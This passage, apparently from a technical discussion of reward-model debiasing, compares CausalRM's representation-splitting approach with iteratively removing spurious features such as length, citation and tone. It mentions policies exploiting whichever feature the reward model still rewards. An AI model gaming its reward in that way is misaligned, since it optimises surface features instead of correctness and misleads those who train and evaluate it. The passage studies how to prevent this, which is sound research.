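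Another argument for methods that split the representation is that they do not target a single feature. CausalRM needs no list of correlates, so its design does not exempt unlisted ones from removal. However, Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing several biases at once does not help unless someone checks the trained policy. CausalRM's published tests for bias cover only length and a stock opening phrase.

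A developer could also keep removing features, first citation, then tone, then whatever the next policy exploits. In the three-feature example, two rounds are enough to leave correctness alone accounting for the preferred response's higher score. But a model that kept tone and removed correctness would fit the labels equally well, so each round depends on someone knowing which feature to keep. A developer who knows this could instead add pairs that differ only in correctness, which would remove the weight from citation and tone at the same time.
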